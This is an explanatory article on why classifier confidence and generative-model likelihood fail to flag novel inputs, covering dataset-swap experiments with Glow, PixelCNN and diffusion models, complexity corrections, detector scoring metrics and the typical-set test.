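# Why model confidence fails to flag novel situations and what that means for oversight

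## What likelihood, confidence and novelty mean, and how detectors are scored

Novelty detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the data the model learned from. It is also called out-of-distribution detection, anomaly detection or open-set recognition. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) found that these fields developed largely separately, but have so much in common that people use their names interchangeably. Novelty detection matters for oversight because a model's good record on familiar inputs is weak evidence about how it will handle unfamiliar ones, so whoever runs the model would like to catch those inputs and pass them to a person. Models already produce two numbers that could serve as warning signals, the likelihood a generative model assigns to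 an input and the confidence a classifier attaches to its answer, but both can be highest on kinds of input that never appeared in training.

A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs outputs two percentages for every picture, one for cat and one for dog, which add up to 100. If it is shown an aeroplane, it still has to divide 100% between cat and dog, and there is no reason to expect an even split. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and point out that the classifier may answer confidently if the aeroplane happens to share the features that separated cats from dogs. For example, if the classifier learned to identify cats by their pointed ears, a tailfin might be enough for it to output "98% cat".

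### New content and new style

The aeroplane is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data. Another cat photograph from the original source would be in-distribution. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, write it as P_test(X, C) ≠ P_train(X, C), where X is the input and C is its category. This means that some combinations of picture and label are more or less common than they were in training.

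A photo of an aeroplane shown to a pet classifier has new content, which the literature calls semantic shift. A cartoon of a cat has familiar content in a new style, which is called covariate shift, and "cat" is still the right answer. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the model should make no prediction under semantic shift. Under covariate shift, one usually wants the model to answer correctly, and an alarm at every cartoon cat would be a nuisance. Li and colleagues add that engineers deliberately build image classifiers so that changes of style don't affect the output, which makes the output unlikely to reveal such changes.

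The formal definitions are less settled than the examples. Wang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in how labels depend on inputs while the mix of inputs stays the same. This is hard to reconcile with the aeroplane example, because adding pictures of aeroplanes changes the mix of inputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* treats a shift in the labels as also shifting the inputs, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines semantic shift as the appearance of classes absent from training. This last definition is the useful one. Many real tests mix the two kinds of shift. For example, an object classifier tested on landscape photographs encounters both new categories and a new style of photography.

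### Likelihood and its units

A generative model learns what the inputs look like, with or without labels. Its likelihood for an input is the probability, or probability density, that it assigns to that input.

A density is probability per unit of width, so it can be arbitrarily large, whereas a probability never exceeds 1. For example, a quantity that always falls between 0 and 0.01, and is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, has a density of 100 there. To get a probability, one has to add up the density over a region. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) stress in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the density at a single point cannot be read as a probability on its own.

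Density also depends on how we record the data, and *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) builds on this fact. If a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then 0.1 and 0.9 have equal density. If we record its square instead, the same two outcomes become 0.01 and 0.81, and the first has nine times the density of the second, because squaring crowds small numbers together.

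Pixels in digital images are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a density model can raise its score without limit by placing ever taller spikes on those numbers, even if it has learned nothing about the images. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes the standard remedy, adding a little uniform noise to every pixel. It shows that the average log-density on the noisy data then cannot exceed the score of a corresponding model that assigns probabilities to the original whole-number images.

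Likelihoods are usually given as logarithms because the raw probabilities are too small to work with. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel), and a model that treats all possible images alike gives each one a probability with more than 7,000 zeros after the decimal point. The logarithm of that probability, called the log-likelihood, is a negative number of manageable size. Taking the logarithm in base 2, flipping its sign and dividing by 3,072 gives bits per dimension, which is roughly the number of bits a compression program built on the model would need for each colour value. Lower bits per dimension therefore mean higher likelihood. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reports 8.00 for the model that treats all images alike and 3.00 for the best model in the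 paper. A gap of only 0.01 bits per dimension, over 3,072 dimensions, makes one image almost two billion times as likely as another.

The likelihood of text is usually reported as perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so text that is harder for the model to predict has higher perplexity. If three tokens in a row get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

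### Confidence and calibration

A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function then turns the scores into percentages by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 4 for cat and 1 for dog become 95% cat. The largest percentage is the softmax confidence. The percentages depend only on the gaps between scores, so −6 for cat and −9 for dog also become 95% cat. Such low scores may indicate that the picture contains neither animal, but dividing by the total removes that information.

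A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, it is calibrated at the 95% level if 95% of its answers are right on the pictures where it was 95% confident. Calibration is useful, but it is measured as an average over a particular stream of inputs, so a classifier that is calibrated on one stream may not be calibrated on another.

Suppose the classifier is perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs. That calibration was measured without aeroplanes, so changing the classifier's confidence on every aeroplane from 50% to 99.9% would not affect it. Now suppose the classifier labels 900 pets and 100 aeroplanes, all with 95% confidence. It is right on 855 pets and no aeroplanes, so its true accuracy is 85.5%. A person reading the output can't tell which answers account for the gap between confidence and accuracy. Smaller changes to the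 input can also cause confident errors. Nalisnick and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration by Louizos and Welling, in which rotating a handwritten digit made a network predict a different digit with high confidence.

A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign of novelty because familiar inputs can also be ambiguous. A blurred photograph of a small furry animal may deserve 50% cat and 50% dog, even though it is an ordinary member of the training data. The aeroplane is new, whatever percentages it gets. Li and colleagues tested how well uncertainty separates ambiguous images from new ones on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared familiar images for which human annotators had found several valid labels with images of categories absent from the classifiers' training. Given one image of each kind, scores based on uncertainty ranked the one from the unseen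 category as more unusual only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Statisticians make a related distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variability in the data and remains however much data one collects, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to settle which model is right. Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty, though it sounds like what an overseer wants, is still uncertainty about which of the available labels to choose. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, a classifier's epistemic uncertainty would shrink to nothing, but a photograph of an aeroplane would still be new to it.

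### Bishop's proposal

Since a classifier only compares labels, an obvious alternative is to examine the input itself. Bishop (1994) proposed a way to do this in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Companies hesitated to use neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of error. He tested his method on a network that monitored the flow of oil in multiphase pipelines.

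The method fits a probability density to the training inputs, ignoring their labels. When the density of a new input falls below a chosen threshold, it flags the network's prediction as untrustworthy. Le Lan and Dinh, who restate the rule, say the threshold is typically set so that 95% of the training distribution lies above it. This fixes the false alarm rate on familiar inputs at 5% in advance and requires no examples of novel inputs, which is useful because nobody knows what those will look like.

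Treating low density as a sign of novelty looked safe for good reasons. A network has little information about regions where it saw few training examples, and density measures how concentrated those examples are. A density model also doesn't have to fit an aeroplane into a list of labels. Le Lan and Dinh observe that anomalies are by definition unlikely and that statisticians call the density a "likelihood", which makes it easy to expect anomalies to have low density. And since total probability is fixed at 1, a model that assigns a lot of it to familiar inputs would seem to have little left for anything else. By 2017, generative models could compute likelihoods for whole images, and a panel at a research workshop was still recommending the idea.

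The argument from total probability is weaker than it sounds, because a model can fit its training data well and still give high likelihood to unrelated inputs. Theis and colleagues consider a blend of a superb image model and a terrible one, in which 99% of the generated images come from the terrible one. The blend's log-likelihood for any image is lower than the superb model's by at most the logarithm of 100. Spread over 3,072 dimensions, that is about 0.002 bits per dimension, which hardly anyone would notice. Their example of a terrible model was white noise, which Bishop's rule would still catch, because there are so many possible noise images that each gets a minute share of the probability. But the same arithmetic holds for any second model. If the second model covers a narrow collection of unrelated pictures instead, the blend keeps its excellent score on familiar inputs while giving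 those pictures very high likelihood.

That argument establishes only a possibility, and nobody trains such blends on purpose. Experiments have to settle whether ordinary training produces anything similar. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found image models that assigned higher likelihood to unfamiliar pictures than to their own training data. Many researchers have since tried to explain this result through the typical set (the outcomes whose log-probability is close to average).

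### How to score a detector

A novelty signal is any number used to decide whether an input is unlike the training data, such as negative log-likelihood or low confidence. Adding a threshold turns the signal into a detector, which flags every input that scores above the threshold. Here are ten invented inputs to the cat-and-dog classifier, in order of their scores on some novelty signal.

| Input | Familiar? | Novelty score |
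|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | No | 0.97 |
| Sailing boat | No | 0.91 |
| Dog under a blanket | Yes | 0.84 |
| Bicycle | No | 0.77 |
| Blurred cat | Yes | 0.62 |
| Teapot | No | 0.55 |
| Dog in snow | Yes | 0.41 |
| Cat on a sofa | Yes | 0.30 |
| Striped cushion | No | 0.22 |
| Dog's face | Yes | 0.08 |

A detector's recall is the share it flags of the inputs it should flag, and its false positive rate is the share it flags of the acceptable inputs. With the threshold at 0.7, the detector catches three of the five unfamiliar inputs (the aeroplane, the boat and the bicycle) and wrongly flags one of the five familiar ones (the dog under the blanket). So recall is 60% at a false positive rate of 20%. People who have to staff a review desk tend to want the figure in this form, because they decide how many false alarms they can handle and then need to know how much the detector will catch at that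 level.

Another way to score a detector is to fix its recall and measure its false positive rate. With only five unfamiliar inputs, the detector has to flag all five to reach 95% recall, so the threshold must drop to about 0.2 to catch the striped cushion. At that threshold, it also flags four of the five familiar pictures, so its false positive rate at 95% recall is 80%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. The inputs in the table form 25 such pairs, and the detector orders 18 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.72. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank familiar inputs as more unusual than unfamiliar ones.

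Wang and colleagues report AUROC throughout, as is standard, and found that other measures correlated strongly with it in their experiments. But detectors with the same AUROC can still differ widely on those other measures. If the dog under the blanket moved to the top of the table and the cushion moved above the dog in snow, the AUROC would still be 0.72. The false positive rate at 95% recall would halve to 40%, but the recall possible with no false alarms would drop from 40% to zero.

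"False positive rate at 95%" can also refer to a different measure, because many papers, including Li and colleagues', count familiar inputs as the "positive" class. In those papers, it is the share of *unfamiliar* inputs that the detector misses when it correctly passes 95% of the familiar ones. On the original table, this is 60%, compared with the 80% above, from the same ten scores. It equals 100% minus the recall at a false positive rate of 5% when unfamiliar inputs are the positive class. Figures that use different conventions need converting before they can be compared.

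### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what researchers know about these signals comes from dataset swaps, in which they train a model on one dataset and score it on another. The results are clean, but "unfamiliar" then means whatever dataset the experimenter picked. Benchmarks run many detectors through the same swaps so that researchers can compare them. Proofs cover every case that meets their assumptions, so most of the debate is about those assumptions.

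Other methods suit models that score or monitor other models. In optimisation experiments, researchers optimise a system's outputs for increasingly high scores from a reward model (a model trained on preference judgements to score outputs) and check whether the outputs' actual quality also improves. In held-out-failure tests, they leave one kind of harm out of a safety classifier's training and check whether the classifier still catches it. Observing deployed systems comes closest to what an overseer needs, because nobody chose the novel cases in advance, but those cases are often unlabelled, which makes misses hard to count.

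## Image models that rate unfamiliar pictures as more likely

If Bishop's rule is right, a model trained on one collection of pictures should give lower likelihoods to pictures from a different collection. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this in 2018 by training models on one collection and testing them on another. For several pairs of collections, the models gave the unfamiliar pictures higher likelihoods, sometimes by a very large margin.

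The main model in the study was Glow, a type of model called a normalizing flow. A flow is a reversible function that turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, called its latent representation. Training adjusts the function until the latent numbers of the training images resemble random draws from a bell curve. Because the function is reversible, researchers can compute the exact probability density the model assigns to any image, whereas many other generative models allow only an approximation.

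One Glow model was trained on CIFAR-10 and then scored images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. Another was trained on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and then scored the handwritten digits of MNIST. Two more models, one trained on SVHN and the other on MNIST, served as comparisons.

| Glow trained on | Pictures scored | Bits per dimension |
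|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test set | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test set | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training set | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test set | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test set | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test set | 1.262 |

Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the CIFAR-10 model assigned a higher likelihood to house numbers than to the photographs it had trained on. The gap between house numbers and the CIFAR-10 test set is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over 3,072 dimensions. A typical house number therefore has roughly 2 to the power 3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The gap between clothing and digits is 1.125 bits per dimension, or about 880 bits over 784 dimensions.

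The whole distribution of likelihoods was shifted higher for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 pictures, so a few outliers did not cause this. Glow models trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and on ImageNet also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than pictures from their own training datasets. The ImageNet model gave slightly higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures too. The gap between CIFAR-10 and house numbers was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged.

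Nalisnick and colleagues repeated the two main swaps with two quite different models. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Both showed the same reversal, so a quirk of Glow can't fully explain it.

### Why the opposite swap works

The reversal happens in only one direction. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers, as Bishop's rule predicts, and a model trained on MNIST gives pictures of clothing lower likelihoods than digits. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) measured both directions in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. Their Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.055, far worse than guessing. When they swapped the datasets, the AUROC was 0.991.

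The bits per dimension in the table suggest a reason. The average number of bits that a model p needs for pictures from a source q is a sum of two parts:

average bits = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the source, the number of bits that even a perfect model would need. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits needed when using the wrong model, and it is zero only when the model matches the source. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on an entropy-based analysis by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2022).

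The true entropy of house numbers is unknown, but the model trained on them gives a rough estimate of 2.06 bits. The CIFAR-10 model needs 2.39 bits, a mismatch penalty of about 0.33. That penalty is far too small to cancel the difference in entropy between the two datasets, which is about 1.4 bits lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs. In the opposite swap, the unfamiliar pictures have higher entropy as well as a mismatch penalty, and both lower their likelihood. The 0.991 is therefore much less reassuring than it looks, because a model that measured only how complicated a picture is would also do well on that swap.

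### The volume term and the variance of the pixels

A flow's log-likelihood splits into two terms that researchers can examine separately:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here z = f(x) is the latent representation of image x. The first term is the density of z under the bell curve. The second, the volume term, measures how much the flow stretches the space around x. If the flow stretches a tiny patch around x into a larger patch of latent space, the patch covers more latent probability, so the density at x goes up.

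Nalisnick and colleagues found that the latent term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10, roughly as hoped, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed it. To test whether the volume term was the cause, they built a constant-volume version of Glow, in which the stretching is the same for every image. It still rated house numbers as more likely than the CIFAR-10 training set. The volume term therefore accounts for the higher ratings in an ordinary Glow model, but they can also occur when that term is the same for every image.

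The constant-volume model was also simple enough to analyse. Suppose two datasets have the same average picture, as CIFAR-10 and SVHN roughly do. Near that average, one can approximate the log-density by a constant, a slope and a curvature. When we average over each dataset and subtract, the constant cancels and the slope contributes nothing. What remains is half the curvature times the difference in variance, meaning how far pixel values spread around their average. The curvature is negative because a bell curve falls away from its peak, so the dataset with *less* spread gets the higher likelihood. With the measured variances filled in for the three colour channels, the predicted advantage of SVHN is

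(1/2σ²) × (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

where σ² is the variance of the latent bell curve and the α's depend on the model's weights. Squares can't be negative, so the formula predicts an advantage for SVHN whatever weights the training produces. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller variance. They also confirmed a further prediction, that moving all pixel values towards middle grey raises an image's likelihood.

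Lu, Hao and Chen showed in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) that variance can't be the general explanation. They added faint random noise to the SVHN pictures of house numbers, which raised the pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. By the variance argument, SVHN should still have been rated as more likely than CIFAR-10, but it was rated as less likely. (The paper gives 0.0064 as the variance of the noise, but the reported change fits 0.0064 as its standard deviation, which is under two of the 256 brightness levels.) The variance formula covers only constant-volume flows, so it may still hold for those. But in ordinary Glow, the decisive property must be something that faint noise destroys, and smoothness is the obvious candidate.

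### Likelihood and compressed file size

There was already a hint of this in 2018. The CIFAR-10 model rated a plain grey square as the most likely image, at 0.589 bits per dimension, and random noise as far less likely, at 15.773. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) followed this up in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, using twelve datasets instead of one or two pairs. They trained Glow and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, on CIFAR-10. Plain coloured squares got the highest likelihoods, followed by three sets of grey pictures with large black backgrounds, then house numbers, then CIFAR-10 itself. Faces and traffic signs came below CIFAR-10, and pure noise came last by a wide margin.

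Those datasets differ in many ways besides complexity, so Serrà and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They took images of random noise, averaged the pixels in blocks of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and so on up to 32 by 32, and scaled the results back to full size. The likelihood rose with each increase in block size, as the pictures became simpler but still showed nothing.

They measured complexity by the size of an image file after lossless compression. Across all twelve datasets, compressed size and likelihood had correlations between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and about −0.77 for models trained on FashionMNIST. File size alone was about as bad at detecting house numbers as the Glow model, with an AUROC of 0.077 against 0.083. The pattern also holds within a single dataset, where extreme cases such as plain squares and pure noise can't inflate the correlation. When Lu and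 colleagues ranked only the CIFAR-10 test pictures, PixelCNN++'s ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking by how well each picture compresses.

Serrà and colleagues proposed a correction that subtracts the complexity:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Both terms are in bits per dimension, L is the compressed size, and a higher S means a more unusual image. Suppose, using invented figures for the compressor, that a photograph of a horse takes 5 bits per dimension with the compressor and 3.4 with the model, so S is −1.6. A house number takes 3 bits with the compressor and 2.4 with the model, so S is −0.6. The house number now counts as more unusual because the model saves fewer bits on it relative to the compressor. The score can also be read as a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as a rival model that isn't specialized for any particular kind of picture.

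For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950, and on digits from 0.001 to 1.000. The gains were smaller for pictures about as complex as CIFAR-10's. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in different categories, the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736. Even that slightly overstates how well the method detects unfamiliar pictures, because the same score separated CIFAR-10's test pictures from its training pictures with an AUROC of 0.618, where the ideal is 0.5. The result could also depend heavily on the choice of compressor. With Glow trained on clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

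The correction did worse in later tests on other training sets. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, applied it to a flow trained on SVHN, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.08, although raw likelihood works well for that pair. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, used a newer kind of model and a different compressor. For the same pair, the correction lowered the AUROC less, from 0.980 to 0.729, but for a model trained on faces it lowered the AUROC from 0.728 to 0.224 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.179 to 0.077 on SVHN. Part of the reason is probably that a complicated picture has a large compressed size, and subtracting a large number makes it look familiar. That doesn't explain why the model trained on faces did worse on SVHN, whose images are simple. Complexity seems to account for most of the variation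 in likelihood, but subtracting it doesn't reliably leave a measure of novelty.

### What flows learn about neighbouring pixels

The correlation with file size doesn't say *how* a model trained on clothing comes to give digits a high likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside the flows, mainly in an older one called RealNVP. Like Glow, it consists of coupling layers. Each coupling layer divides the pixels into two groups, for example the black and white squares of a checkerboard, and uses one group to transform the other:

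y = (x + t) × eˢ

Here x is a pixel in the group that changes. A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from the pixels in the other group. The volume term is the sum of all the s values, so training rewards large scales. But large scales also push the latent numbers away from zero, where the bell curve is highest, unless x + t is already tiny. The layer can therefore use a large scale without greatly reducing the latent term only if −t is an accurate prediction of the pixel. If the prediction errors shrink from 0.1 to 0.01, the layer can stretch ten times as much without changing the latent term, and the extra stretching adds about 3.3 bits for that pixel.

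In a checkerboard mask, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels in almost any picture have similar colours. A network that learns this from shirts and shoes can apply it to digits without having seen any. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the predictions and found that they were good for both clothing and digits. The scales were largest in plain backgrounds and big patches of one colour, which fits the high likelihood of simple pictures. This also fits the later noise experiment, because faint noise makes each pixel slightly harder to predict from its neighbours.

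Kirichenko and colleagues also describe a less obvious mechanism, which they call coupling layer co-adaptation. When the layers had to predict the bottom half of a picture from the top half and vice versa, the first layer did badly, but the second and third were nearly perfect, even on digits. A network trained on clothing could not predict half of a digit from the other half, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half into the bottom half, where the second layer could read it.

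If these mechanisms cause the reversal, blocking them should reduce it. One method was to put a bottleneck, a very narrow layer, inside the prediction networks so that they couldn't just copy their input. In the flow trained on clothing, bottlenecks of width 50 or 10 made digits much less likely than clothing, while the likelihood of clothing stayed about the same. Another method was to make information pass through several layers before it could return to the part of the picture it came from, which also made clothing more likely than digits on average. In the flow trained on faces, both methods narrowed the gap, but house numbers remained slightly more likely than faces. So the mechanisms contribute to the reversal, but blocking them doesn't always eliminate it.

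Flows have enough capacity to give different datasets different likelihoods. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained one to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, it separated the two cleanly. But the same flow gave a third dataset, of house numbers, about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. The earlier example of two blended models showed that a model can fit the training pictures well and still give high likelihoods to others. Kirichenko and colleagues prove a stronger result: for any bounded density and any finite set of other pictures, a second density agrees with the first on every training picture and is as high as one likes on the others. Which solution a model reaches depends on its architecture and training procedure.

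Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, changed a different part of the design, the bell curve. Clothing falls into separate groups such as trousers and sneakers, and a flow that maps separate groups onto a single bell curve has to put something in between them. In a two-dimensional example with two clusters, a single bell curve gave points in the empty middle an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of the real data. With two bell curves, the average for those points fell to −40.11. Two curves also sharply lowered the likelihood that models trained only on trousers and sneakers assigned to digits. But the method needed groups of very similar pictures, and even with a small, hand-picked part of CIFAR-10 it had a limited effect on Glow.

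Kirichenko and colleagues ran their pictures through an image classifier trained on ImageNet and fitted flows to its internal features instead of to the pixels. For the flow trained on faces, the AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.063 to 0.9999. The CIFAR-10 flow reached only 0.733 on house numbers, which is much better than 0.06 but would still leave many of them undetected. Each picture had 1,792 features, more than half the number of pixel values, so a large number of dimensions can't be the only reason the pixel models failed.

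### Diffusion models and other recent tests

Explanations based on coupling layers don't cover PixelCNNs and VAEs, which have none. Osada and colleagues tested five kinds of flow, two of them without coupling layers, on pictures they gradually simplified by blurring or made more complex by adding noise. In all five, simpler pictures landed nearer the dense centre of the latent bell curve or its equivalent. This could explain why the constant-volume Glow model still rated house numbers as more likely. Even when every picture is stretched equally, simple ones end up where the density is high.

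Better image generators still show the reversal. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, produce far better pictures than Glow. But when Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained one on CIFAR-10 in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, it still gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. Bomatter and colleagues found the same with flow matching, a more recent method that trains a model to move noise smoothly towards an image. The table compares AUROCs for raw likelihood.

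| Model | Tested by | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN | Trained on SVHN, tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP | Kirichenko and colleagues | 0.060 | 0.984 |
| Glow | Kirichenko and colleagues | 0.055 | 0.991 |
| PixelCNN++ | Serrà and colleagues | 0.083 | not reported |
| Flow matching | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.105 | 0.980 |

*Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports large gains in detecting images of house numbers as unfamiliar. But it used a typicality test, which flags both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods, so the result doesn't show that raw likelihood now works for this task.

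Some image models rate simple pictures as most likely even when they have been trained on nothing simple. In a recent study, Lu and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 training picture that their models rated as least likely, a very complicated one, and trained new models on that picture alone. They then ranked the whole CIFAR-10 test set by likelihood. Glow's new ranking had correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 with its ranking from the full training set, and iGPT, a model that predicts pixels the way a language model predicts words, reached 0.94 to 0.96. For iGPT, the preference appeared only with training, since an untrained copy had a correlation of just 0.03. Glow had some of it before training, with a correlation of 0.48. PixelCNN++ was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.13 after training on the single picture. It seems to have given higher ratings to pictures that resembled its training picture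 in colour and texture.

All of this evidence comes from a narrow set of tests. The same few datasets appear in almost every paper, mostly at 32 by 32 pixels, and none of these studies scored images with the largest commercial generators. SVHN became the standard example because models fail so dramatically on it. Results also depend on how researchers prepare the images. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier detector whose AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CelebA was 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the smaller pictures and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging had blurred one dataset, and the detector was responding to the blur.

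The famous swaps also change both the content and the complexity of the images, the latter by a large amount, whereas a new kind of object photographed in the usual way may be no simpler than the training data. CIFAR-100 comes closest to that case, although some of its categories overlap with CIFAR-10's. When Serrà and colleagues tested models trained on CIFAR-10 against it, raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.582 with Glow and 0.526 with PixelCNN++, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

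## The typical-set explanation and the test built on it

A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, but it never generates a house number. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that both facts have the same cause. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the inputs with the highest density can be ones a model almost never generates. If house numbers are such inputs, a detector should flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones.

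### Why samples avoid the densest point

A standard Gaussian in d dimensions produces lists of d independent numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density of a point x is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The first term is the same everywhere and the second is largest at the centre, so the density peaks there.

Samples from a high-dimensional standard Gaussian almost never land near the centre, where the density is highest. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of its d squared coordinates, which each average 1, so the sample lies about √d from the centre. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, which gives a radius of about 55.4, and nearly all samples fall between 53 and 58. The log-density at the centre exceeds a typical sample's by about d/2, or 1,536 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so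 the density there is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high.

Samples rarely fall near the centre because there is so little space there. Doubling the distance from the centre multiplies the space at that distance by 2 to the power 3,071. The chance of landing at distance r is proportional to r^(d−1) × e^(−r²/2). The first factor accounts for the space and the second for the density, and their product peaks at √(d−1). Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey picture, which has the highest density even though samples never look like it.

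### The definition and its guarantee

The thin shell at radius √d is an example of a typical set. The general definition uses the entropy H, which is the average of −log p(x) over samples from p. A sequence of N inputs belongs to the typical set if

| −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) − H | ≤ ε

for some small ε. In other words, the inputs are on average about as improbable as samples from p usually are. For a single input from the standard Gaussian, the condition becomes ½ |d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes the shell.

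The asymptotic equipartition property, a form of the law of large numbers, guarantees that independent samples from p satisfy

−(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) → H as N → ∞

For large enough N, the typical set holds more than 1 − ε of the probability, but it can leave out the most probable sequence. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, which is over 10^70 times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But about 10^290 sequences have exactly 600 heads, so together they are far more probable than the all-heads sequence.

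The guarantee applies to long sequences of independent draws. It covers a single sample from the Gaussian because the sample's 3,072 coordinates are independent and form such a sequence, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, know of similar guarantees only for log-concave distributions (a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian) and for sequences whose statistics stay the same throughout, and neither describes photographs. The log-likelihoods of individual photographs may therefore vary widely around their average, as they do in CIFAR-10.

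### Testing a batch of pictures

Nalisnick and colleagues turn the definition into a test for a batch of M inputs. They estimate H by averaging the negative log-likelihood over the training pictures. Then they draw 50 random batches of size M, with repeats allowed (the bootstrap), from 5,000 held-out pictures from the familiar source. For each batch, they compute the absolute gap between its average negative log-likelihood and H, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these gaps. The test flags a new batch if its gap is above the threshold.

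With the Glow model from the 2018 experiments, a very large batch of CIFAR-10 test pictures would have a gap of about 0.08 bits per dimension, and a very large batch of house-number pictures would have a gap of about 1.00. Chance variation in the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the batch size, so the test can use a tighter threshold for larger batches.

The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. The test wrongly flagged up to 2% of familiar batches for the models trained on colour pictures, and 1% to 5% for those trained on clothing. NotMNIST is a collection of letters in many typefaces.

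| Model | Trained on | Batches from | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
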